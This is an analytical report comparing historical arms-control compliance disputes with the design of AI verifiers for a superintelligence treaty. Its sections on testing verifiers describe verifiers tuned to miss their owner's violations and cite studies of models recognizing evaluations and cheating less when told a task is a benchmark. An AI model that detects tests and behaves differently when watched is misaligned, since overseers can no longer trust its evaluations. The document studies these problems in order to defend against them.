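The offer of October 1985 relied on Moscow's counter-accusation that the new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain broke the treaty because they weren't on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that it was only modernizing older radars, as the treaty permitted. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, and the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich thinks it deserved a closer look than they gave it. But even if the complaint was sound, it had no bearing on the purpose of the Siberian radar.

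The space-tracking explanation was easier to test than it first appeared, because a radar built to follow satellites should be well placed and well aimed to do it. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking satellites. They also thought it ill-suited to guiding interceptors, which was the Pentagon's main worry, and argued that an unfinished radar was not yet a violation. Soviet representatives in the consultative commission eventually had to concede that it would track space objects poorly. The owner of a real space-tracking radar could have given technical reasons for its location and direction. Once Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were handling the issue, they don't appear to have used the space-tracking argument in private, and instead asked what they could get for giving up the radar.

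That isn't conclusive on its own, since an innocent government may also make concessions to end a dispute. It is stronger evidence when combined with the radar's design.

Koch and colleagues conclude that neither the commission nor the treaty's 1988 review conference brought the dispute closer to an end. Podvig and Woolf, though, credit the commission with helping both sides agree on what the complaint was about. Both assessments are fair, because the commission got a damaging admission out of the Soviet delegates but had no way to turn it into a finding.

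The Soviets gave in because they wanted other things more than the radar. American officials had warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that Moscow wanted to stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty and building its own missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative. American pressure was less consistent than the warnings suggest. In March 1987 President Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was essential for future ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still in place.

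The Reagan administration also had motives of its own for accusing the Soviet Union, although the charge was correct. It made the charge public shortly after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and a Soviet violation helped it answer critics.

Some evidence of Soviet intent emerged, but too late to matter. Former officials said the Soviet government had known the site would break the treaty but expected the United States to treat this as a technicality. The legal alternative, at Norilsk in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost. When Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, he said it had taken the leadership four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues don't believe him, partly because in November 1987 he had signed an internal memorandum with negotiating guidance on the radar.

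Talks sometimes settle a case quickly. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. START banned adding warheads to an existing type and required new types to look different, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the old missile. Podvig and Woolf note that this breach could have been militarily significant, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar had little military value. The United States chose not to make an issue of it. Neither side wanted a fight, so they agreed in the treaty's joint commission that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container to help inspectors tell the two apart.

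### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Its on-site inspections ended in May 2001, and after that each country had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

The United States raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in diplomatic meetings in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the accusation throughout and said it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a forbidden range. The United States declared Russia in material breach in December 2018 and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The treaty ended six months later.

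The treaty let a country test a ship- or air-launched missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land, but the country could not then put that missile on a truck. According to the United States, Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometers, and had tested it only at shorter ranges from the mobile launcher it was later deployed with. Russia apparently answered that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. The factual question was therefore whether the two sets of tests involved the same missile.

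Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence on this was, by all indications, convincing. But Washington shared it only with some NATO allies, and never with Russia or the public. It didn't name the missile until late 2017 or describe the violation publicly until November 2018. The Special Verification Commission, the joint body for such disputes, first met about the case in late 2016, three years after the United States had raised it. Russia very probably knew which missile Washington meant, so its complaints about missing details, though accurate, sound like a stall. Much of the delay came from the United States, which had intelligence sources to protect.

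Russia made three accusations in return. It said the United States was using forbidden intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile-defense tests, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. It also objected to American land-based missile-defense sites that used the Mk-41, a launcher from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied breaking the treaty.

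Stefanovich argues that Russia's accusations were serious. Russia had complained about the target missiles in 1999 and about drones in the early 2000s, long before anyone accused it over the 9M729, and it raised the drones in the Special Verification Commission, the proper forum for such matters. The commission didn't meet between 2003 and 2016, which Russia blames on American unwillingness to discuss its concerns. By his account, Russia looked for a compromise until 2019, and only then demanded that the United States scrap these systems. Almost immediately after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41-type launcher.

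The dates are the strongest part of this case. A complaint from 1999 can't have been invented to answer a charge made in 2013, although Russia may have revived it for that purpose. The test also supports Russia's claim that such a launcher can fire a cruise missile from land. It doesn't show that the launchers already at the missile-defense sites were ready to do so, and an inspection of those sites would have been better evidence. None of the three complaints helps to answer whether the 9M729 was legal, because both countries could have been breaking the treaty.

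If Russia was stalling, it partly succeeded, because it deployed the missile while the argument went on. But it also lost the treaty, and it is hard to know how much Moscow minded. Podvig and Woolf doubt that it was fully committed to keeping the treaty. Stefanovich replies that abandoning it was never official policy and that Russia kept seeking a technical solution until early 2019.

Russia could have supported its denial by identifying the missile it had fired from the fixed launcher and letting American experts compare it with the 9M729. The United States could have shown its test data to Russian specialists, or to experts both sides trusted, at some risk to its sources. If Russia had refused the comparison after seeing the data, it would have looked much more like it was stalling than if it had refused before. The draft superintelligence agreement would allow the same impasse, because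 neither country has to show the other the intelligence behind an accusation.

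## Testing whether a dissent is honest

Nobody could check whether the Polish officers in Korea would have recognized a smuggled fighter if the South had smuggled it. An AI verifier is easier to test because its owners can run the same software on hundreds of cases before any dispute begins. The parties to an agreement could therefore require each verifier to pass a test in order to vote. A verifier that failed would lose its vote until it passed, and nobody would have to prove that its owners meant it to fail.

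This rule would also exclude honest verifiers that perform poorly, but that would lose little information. If a verifier detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms in 5% of clean cases, its verdict of "no violation" divides the odds of a violation by 9.5. The same verdict from a verifier with the same false alarm rate that detects only 30% of violations divides them by less than 1.4.

### Fixing the verifier in advance

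A test means little if the owners can change the software afterward. Before any dispute, each side would have to commit to one version of its verifier, including the starting belief, the threshold, the definitions and the kinds of evidence it accepts. It could deposit a cryptographic hash instead of showing its rival the software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, an inspector would check that the file in use had the same fingerprint.

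*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check AI models that run on somebody else's computers. The model's owner deposits fingerprints of its structure and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and commits to thresholds for how far two honest runs may differ. Nobody can change these thresholds during a dispute.

Someone also has to confirm that the fixed version is the one that examined the real evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem at agencies that use AI to score grant applications but keep the model and the scoring rules confidential. In its design, an outside auditor receives a technical certificate showing what ran and handles appeals from applicants.

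Owners will have honest reasons to update a verifier, since training methods change quickly and an old version may miss new kinds of violation. Each update would need a new test, and the old version should keep its vote during testing. Otherwise an owner could withdraw its verifier for an update in the middle of a dispute.

### Twenty planted violations

Suppose testers mix 20 staged violations into a larger set of clean cases, and a verifier fails if it misses six or more. An honest verifier with a detection rate of 90% misses two on average and fails about 1.1% of the time. A verifier tuned to detect only 30% misses 14 on average and passes about once in 23,000 tests.

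Twenty cases are too few to catch milder tuning reliably. A verifier that detects 70% of violations would pass about four times in ten, so testers who want to catch it need more cases.

| True detection rate | Chance of passing with 20 planted violations (at most 5 misses) | Chance of passing with 100 (at most 17 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 27.1% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 0.2% |
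| 50% | 2.1% | practically zero |
| 30% | 0.004% | practically zero |

The test measures the combined effect of all the settings, so small changes that look harmless one by one would still cause misses if together they reversed verdicts. For this to work, an answer of "cannot tell" on a planted violation must also count as a miss. The test includes clean cases because a verifier that always accuses would catch all 20 planted violations.

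A verifier tuned to miss only the violation its owner plans is harder to detect. Suppose it never reports a training run spread over several sites, and only two of the 20 planted cases are of that kind. If it catches 90% of the other 18, it still passes about nine times in ten. One remedy is to let the rival write the cases, since it will include the violations it fears most, and to require the verifier to pass on each kind separately. But the rival might then write cases that no honest verifier could solve. Making the rival's own verifier take the same test is only a partial check on this, because the rival knows the answers.

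The owner must not see the questions beforehand, and it will not want to hand its model to the people who wrote them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that dealt with both problems. OpenMined put a model supplied by Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that kept each side's material hidden from the other. The evaluation took under two hours. Both the model (GPT-2, already very old) and the questions were public stand-ins, so the trial put no real secrets at risk. Yao and colleagues object that enclaves require everyone to trust the single company that supplies them, which would be awkward if the company were American and the verifier Chinese.

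### When a verifier recognizes the test

A verifier that can tell a test from a real case could answer honestly in the test and still protect its owner in real cases. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then found that adjusting its internal activity made it behave during the test as it did with real users. This countermeasure requires access to the model's internals, which a state is unlikely to give to a rival.

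Ordinary models are already good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' scores are equivalent to picking the test from a random pair of one test and one real record 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three American companies' model families. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

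The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-related decisions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and a wrong description pushed its success rate in the opposite direction from a right one.

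Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In a small experiment that peralice (2026) calls very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed its predecessor's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic did not want its models to adjust their behavior for tests, and a verifier whose owner did want that would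 presumably be better at it.

Testers can make it harder for a verifier to lie only about the real case by hiding that case among planted ones. The verifier would get all the records in the same format, without country names, and would have to give every verdict before anyone revealed which case was real. In a separate test, testers could submit the same record twice, with the data center labeled American once and Chinese once. If the verifier reports a violation for the American label and answers "cannot tell" for the Chinese one, it is biased, and the testers can show this without knowing whether there was a violation. However, the records themselves may reveal the country, since a site full of Huawei chips is probably in China regardless of the label.

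Planted cases may also be unrealistic. Engineers have to guess how a cheat would behave, and a real cheat will probably take precautions they didn't think of, so if verifiers detect 90% of staged cases, they are likely to detect a smaller share of real ones. The two countries could create more realistic cases by staging forbidden-looking runs in their own working data centers, though this would be expensive and might reveal how those sites operate.

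The verifier's record in real disputes would be better evidence, but there will be very few disputes. Suppose there have been six, three about the verifier's owner and three about its rival, and the verifier dissented in all of its owner's cases and none of the others. If the three dissents had been spread at random, they would all have fallen in the owner's cases one time in 20. That is suspicious, but the owner can reply that the accusations against it were weaker, and by then it has already used three dissents.

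### Blind tests for chemical laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has long run a system of this kind. Any member state's laboratory can apply to analyze samples for it, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, but must first pass regular tests. In each test, a laboratory gets six samples and 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds in them (Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one such round). To qualify, it needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests, and it normally has to take at least one test a year.

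OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. It also gives each laboratory's grades. Four fall short of the standard, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Both Russian laboratories got an A in every test they took from 2023 to 2025, while one of the two American ones got a B. These grades would make it hard for a Russian diplomat to call the tests rigged or for an American one to dismiss the Russian chemists as incompetent.

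Good grades on proficiency tests don't show that a state laboratory would report a chemical that incriminated its own government. The laboratories also know when they are being tested, because the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* calls for the OPCW to tell them the test's purpose when the samples arrive.

In real cases the OPCW has other protections. Its Director-General chooses the laboratories, more than one of them analyses the samples, and the OPCW doesn't disclose which ones. It can also send control samples that its own laboratory has prepared, so it already knows what they contain. A laboratory that can't tell which sample is the control risks being caught if it falsifies any result.

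### The Spiez laboratory

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), Britain then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently, using samples that the OPCW's own team would collect. Two laboratories confirmed that the three people in hospital had been exposed to a toxic chemical, and two others found it in samples from the surroundings. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results matched Britain's.

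Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named one of the four, the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported him as saying that Moscow had received confidential information from the laboratory, and that the samples contained a different chemical, BZ, which incapacitates people for days, along with one of the ingredients for making it. Lavrov said that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that the Soviet Union had never developed it. He acknowledged in the same speech that the laboratory had also found A-234, which is Novichok. Lavrov had called BZ a nerve agent, but Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) points out that it is not one, and that the Soviet Union or Russia had its own variant.

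Spiez could not correct him because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality. According to Tsoy, it replied on Twitter that only the OPCW could comment, and added that it had no doubt that Britain had correctly identified Novichok.

On 18 April the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the BZ ingredient was in a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had found and reported it, as they were supposed to, and none had found any other chemical. Lavrov had taken their correct result from a quality check and presented it as a rival finding.

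He needed only a true detail taken out of context and a laboratory that couldn't reply, not a dissenting laboratory. The claim blocked nothing formally, because the OPCW's staff had already sent their report to the member states. But the explanation took four days, and even then listeners had to trust Üzümcü, because the OPCW withholds the full laboratory reports from states to protect the laboratories' identities.

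An agreement that uses AI verifiers could avoid much of this with little extra work. Before sending out the cases, the testers would deposit a digital fingerprint of the list of planted ones, then publish the list once all the verdicts were in. Anyone could then confirm that a puzzling result came from a planted case and that the testers hadn't invented the plant afterward. The testers would have to write new cases each time, since verifiers could recognize the published ones.

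### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Planted cases show how reliable a verifier usually is, but they don't settle who is right in a particular dispute. When the dispute is about a calculation, computer scientists have a much stronger method, called refereed delegation. Suppose the United States and China run the same verifier on the same power records and announce different outputs. At least one of them has made a mistake or lied. A referee whose computer is too small to run the whole program can still find out who, as Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed, provided that at least one side is honest. It works like this:

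1. Both sides run the program and keep enough of a record to produce a fingerprint of the computer's complete state at any step.
2. The referee asks each for its fingerprint at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the two runs parted ways in the second half. If not, they did so in the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until a single step remains. Both sides agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
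4. The referee carries out that one step and sees who got it wrong.

A program with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of steps left to check. Neither side can change its claims between rounds, since it has already committed to its fingerprints. *Specular* (2022), which summarizes the method, notes that the two sides must not collude. Rival states seem unlikely to do so. Canetti and colleagues built a working prototype for ordinary Windows programs.

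Neural networks are harder, partly because a single snapshot of a large model takes up many gigabytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to them by narrowing the dispute in two phases. The referee first finds the training step where the two runs diverged, then the single mathematical operation within that step, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers. Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

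To save space, the two sides store only occasional snapshots and rerun the disputed stretch of training in finer detail. With 20 snapshots at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training and need a few hundred gigabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, they repeat about 1% but need a few terabytes.

Rounding adds a larger overhead. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. Two honest countries could therefore get different fingerprints. Arun and colleagues wrote software that forces every chip to use the same order. With it, training a billion-parameter model took 67% longer on one high-end chip and 374% longer on a weaker one. Both sides also have to do the whole computation, which at least doubles the total computing required.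 Even so, a cryptographic proof that one side computed correctly would require far more, at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

The software handled only one chip at a time. The training runs that an AI agreement would cover use many thousands, and extending the software to that scale was still future work.

Yao and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by accepting small differences. Their system slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by 0.3%. In tests on four models, a dispute took 11 to 13 steps, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. The system also uses deposits and time limits to discourage frivolous disputes. But when the remaining difference is small, the last step may go to a committee vote, and the guarantee then depends on an honest majority. Rival states would have to agree on who sits on the committee, which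 is the same problem they had in choosing the verifiers.

### Calculations and judgments

With these methods, a referee could establish whether a deposited verifier gives the verdict its owner announces. It could also check whether repeating a declared training run with the declared data and program produces the model a country says it produced. It could do much less about a secret run, because the suspect denies there is any computation to repeat.

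The two sides must also start from the same inputs. If someone has tampered with the power meter, both countries can process the false reading correctly and the referee will confirm the result. An inspector would have to check the meter in person. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that such physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

Most importantly, the method settles a dispute only when both sides accept the same program. In the earlier example, two verifiers reached opposite verdicts because one started from a belief of 20% and the other from 1%. A referee would trace the disagreement to those two numbers, but no calculation in either program shows which is right. The same problem arises with the company that trained a model in two halves, where the verifiers disagree about what counts as one run. Tracing the disagreement still helps, because it replaces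 "our system detected no violation" with "we assumed that violations are rare", which outsiders can discuss. Better still, the parties could agree on the number beforehand.

Related work shows how a referee could choose between two verifiers that follow different programs. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a method in which two rival advocates, at least one of them honest, help a referee decide which of two models is more accurate. The referee looks only at cases where the models disagree, since they are equally accurate on the rest. The advocates report the true answer for each case. If their reports conflict, the referee checks one of the disputed answers itself and then believes whichever advocate was right. One resource-intensive check can therefore be enough, although the advocates may have to do an enormous amount of computing.

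This would work well for staged violations, where somebody knows the truth. For a suspected secret run, the expensive check is a site inspection, which the suspect may be able to block.

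## Deadlines and the risk of judging too early

A deadline limits how long a government suspected of a violation can delay a site inspection. It also limits how long inspectors have to find out what happened, and a government that knows the date can use up most of that time by stalling.

### What a deadline can bind

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. The draft superintelligence agreement gives the accused only hours or days to reply, but there is no penalty for a late reply unless the council agrees to impose one.

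An agreement can set deadlines for the accused to reply or open a site, for the verifiers to give a verdict, or for the council to make a finding. Each can meet its deadline without moving the case forward. The accused can send an empty reply, or open the site but keep the server room locked. A verifier can answer "cannot tell" on the last day. The council can also miss its deadline, and it is hard to see who would punish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that the US Congress can give an agency a nonbinding time frame, a hard deadline or a deadline with a penalty, and that people harmed by a delay can sue. Even then, courts will order only what the law requires the agency to do. A council of states usually has no such court above it, so the agreement itself has to specify what happens when a deadline passes.

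Someone must also be able to extend the deadline, because inspectors sometimes have good reason to need another two weeks. If the accused can extend it alone, it can delay judgment indefinitely. An accuser will usually grant more time only if it expects to learn something, since the delay hurts it most, but one with a weak case may prefer to stop before anyone finds the innocent explanation. The best choice is probably the head of the inspection team, who knows which checks are unfinished, with a cap on the total extension.

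Late evidence causes problems no matter who makes the finding. If a government hands over six weeks of server logs two days before a finding is due, ignoring them might condemn an innocent country, but allowing more time would reward the government for waiting. An earlier cutoff for evidence helps, with an exception for material the government couldn't have produced sooner.

A very large set of documents does the same damage even when it arrives on time. In December 2002 Iraq gave UN inspectors a weapons declaration of about 12,000 pages, according to Koch and colleagues. At 200 pages a day, one analyst would need 60 working days to read it, and twelve analysts would need a week. The length alone doesn't show bad faith, since the UN had demanded a complete account. The rules could require an index that links each disputed point to the pages that address it, and treat the declaration as late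 until the index arrives.

The main choice is between a fixed deadline and a clock that pauses while the accused government withholds access. Suppose inspectors have 60 days from the accusation, and the government keeps them out for the first 45. With a fixed deadline, they have 15 days left to inspect. With a pausing clock, they get the full 60 days on site but don't report until day 105. A fixed deadline suits a violator with something to hide at the site, while a pausing clock suits one that only needs time. A third option is to pause the clock but set an outer limit, such as day 120 in this example.

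| Accused withholds access for | Fixed date | Stopping clock | Stopping clock with outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60 days on site, report on day 60 | 60 days on site, day 60 | 60 days on site, day 60 |
| 45 days | 15 days on site, day 60 | 60 days on site, day 105 | 60 days on site, day 105 |
| 100 days | No time on site, day 60 | 60 days on site, day 160 | 20 days on site, day 120 |
| 300 days | No time on site, day 60 | 60 days on site, day 360 | No time on site, day 120 |

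The outer limit doesn't guarantee a good inspection, but it ends the delay, and the record shows who caused it.

The two sides may also argue about when the clock has stopped, because access is usually partial. In the winter of 2002 to 2003, Iraq opened its sites but tried to set conditions on the inspectors' use of helicopters and surveillance planes. One official should be able to rule on this alone, because if the whole council had to agree that the accused was withholding access, the accused could block that decision as well.

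### Acting now or waiting

How long a council should wait depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a country is running a forbidden project. Acting against an innocent country would do 40 units of harm, and letting a real violator finish would do 100. (The units are arbitrary and the numbers invented.) Acting in time against a real violator stops the project and does no harm. If the council acts now, it has a 30% chance of punishing an innocent country, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 40, or 12.

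It can instead wait for an inspection that will settle the matter. It then loses only if the project exists and finishes before the inspection does. If q is the chance that a real project finishes first, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × q × 100, or 70q. Waiting is better when 70q is less than 12, or q is below about 17%.

In the earlier example of a violator deciding whether to stall, the project had a 5% chance of finishing within three months and a 20% chance within six. Waiting three months for an inspection would be worthwhile, with an expected loss of 3.5, but waiting six months would not, because the expected loss would rise to 14.

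| Belief in a violation | Expected loss from acting now | Waiting is better if the chance of finishing first is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 93% |
| 50% | 20 | 40% |
| 70% | 12 | 17% |
| 90% | 4 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2 | 2.1% |

Two governments can therefore disagree about whether to wait without either reasoning badly. If the project has a 20% chance of finishing first, a government that is 50% sure of a violation should wait and one that is 90% sure should act.

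When the council should act also depends heavily on the kind of action. A mistaken military strike might cause a loss of 400 instead of 40. At 70% confidence, the expected loss from acting would then be 120, while the expected loss from waiting could never exceed 70, so the council should wait however fast the project is moving. If it can halt the project with a reversible measure that does little harm, such as an interim freeze, it can act much earlier.

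The calculation understates the loss from waiting because it assumes that the inspection gives a clear answer. If the answer is clear only half the time, and the council acts whenever it is unclear, the council will still punish half of the innocent countries it suspects. This adds 6 to the expected loss from waiting and lowers the threshold from 17% to about 8.6%. A government that limits what inspectors can see therefore makes early action more sensible, even if it is only protecting ordinary secrets.

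### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest statistical evidence on rushed judgments comes from American drug approvals. Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return it was to review nine in ten applications within six months for the most important drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. Missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff.

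In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind of label warning. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

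The FDA replied that the data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. After the corrections, among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, four or five of the near-deadline drugs would have had problems, so the result depends on eight or nine drugs.

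In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and others first looked at timing, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines existed, the most important drugs, if still under review, were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Their chance of approval then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. For ordinary drugs, the rush came in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to ten months, the rush moved too, which is hard to explain on medical grounds.

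Carpenter and colleagues then studied safety in 337 drugs, accounting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety, though the second figure is very imprecise. They also had more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue some dosage forms of these drugs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

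Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time for both. After the deadlines took effect, fewer drugs went to an advisory committee before approval. There was weaker evidence that drugs approved close to a deadline were especially unlikely to have gone to one.

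Another possible explanation is that some drugs are harder to judge. Reviewers might spend every available day on a drug with worrying trial results, and it might later cause safety problems however carefully they worked. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had replied to the first study, argued that the 2012 study left out obvious factors of this kind and still contained data errors. With cleaned data and additional factors, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

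Later work by others gives some support to the idea of rushing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, when officials like to finish pending work. About a fifth of approvals come in a surge before the December holidays, and those drugs have worse safety records. There is no obvious reason for reviews of difficult drugs to end in December, although companies might time their applications. A Cato Institute publication with the same title summarizes the researchers' suggestions that regulators could spread approvals more evenly, or hold some drugs from busy periods for a second review before the final decision.

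Deadlines clearly change when the FDA decides. They probably also make some decisions worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Patients also got useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits may have been larger than the harm, so this evidence doesn't show that the deadlines were a mistake. The comparison with treaties is loose, since a drug company wants a quick decision and an accused government often doesn't. But if deadlines harm the last stage of a review in particular, an arms inspectorate could protect that stage by setting the cutoff for evidence well before the date of the finding, so that its experts have time to argue about the evidence and write down their doubts.

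### Iraq's declarations in the 1990s

In Iraq, years of stalling ended in a war over weapons the country no longer had. After a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. A UN commission called UNSCOM inspected the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied.

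Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed missiles and some chemical weapons and denied any biological weapons or nuclear weapons program. Inspections that June and September proved the nuclear denial false. In August the Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure". Koch and colleagues list fifteen declarations that Iraq submitted under that description between March 1992 and March 1998, five of them on biological weapons alone.

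Inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they quickly gave inspectors new documents and blamed him for the earlier omissions. The documents showed that Iraq had produced biological weapons and had hoped to build a nuclear bomb in a crash program.

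Iraq also obstructed the inspectors more openly. A special directorate followed them to prevent surprise visits. In October 1997 Iraq accused the Americans among them of spying and expelled most of them. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a return in February 1998, but Iraq stopped the inspections again that October. It promised full cooperation in November, but a month later UNSCOM reported new restrictions. The United States and Britain responded with a 70-hour bombing campaign, and Iraq didn't let inspectors back for almost four years.

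UNSCOM had nonetheless destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles. Its hardest remaining questions concerned what Iraq had destroyed on its own. Early in the inspections, Saddam had ordered chemical weapons and missiles destroyed in secret, along with many of the incriminating records. A CIA study that Koch and colleagues cite called the pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraq would hide something and, when inspectors found out, try to correct the violation secretly and without paperwork, which looked like more hiding.

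### Three and a half months of inspections

In November 2002, with the United States threatening to invade, the Security Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. The Council demanded immediate cooperation but set no date for its own final judgment. A new commission, UNMOVIC, started inspecting on 27 November under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. By late January, inspectors had entered every site they had asked to see, and Iraq had been slow only once (UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003)). But Iraq's 12,000-page declaration had provided no new documentary evidence.

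Blix (2003) gave the Council a mixed account on 7 March in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. Iraq had argued that its Al Samoud 2 missiles were within the permitted range, but an international panel of experts calculated that they were not. Iraq had accepted the missiles' destruction, and 34 had already been destroyed. It was also digging up a site where it said it had destroyed bombs in 1991, and had found eight complete bombs. Inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week.

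Intelligence agencies had reported mobile biological weapons laboratories and hidden underground facilities. Inspectors searched for these but found none, although they found trucks with food-testing laboratories. The IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

Much of Iraq's cooperation came after the end of January, and both camps in the Council cited it in their arguments. Scoop's *Several Security Council members call for more inspections in Iraq* reports that German foreign minister Joschka Fischer said the progress made a second resolution against Iraq unnecessary, though he agreed that inspections could not go on forever. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, others replied that Iraq had not really decided to comply and had acted only because it faced an imminent attack. They were probably right about the cause, and Blix himself partly credited outside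 pressure, so giving inspections more time required keeping up the threat. In the 1990s the threat had become less credible once most of the coalition's troops went home.

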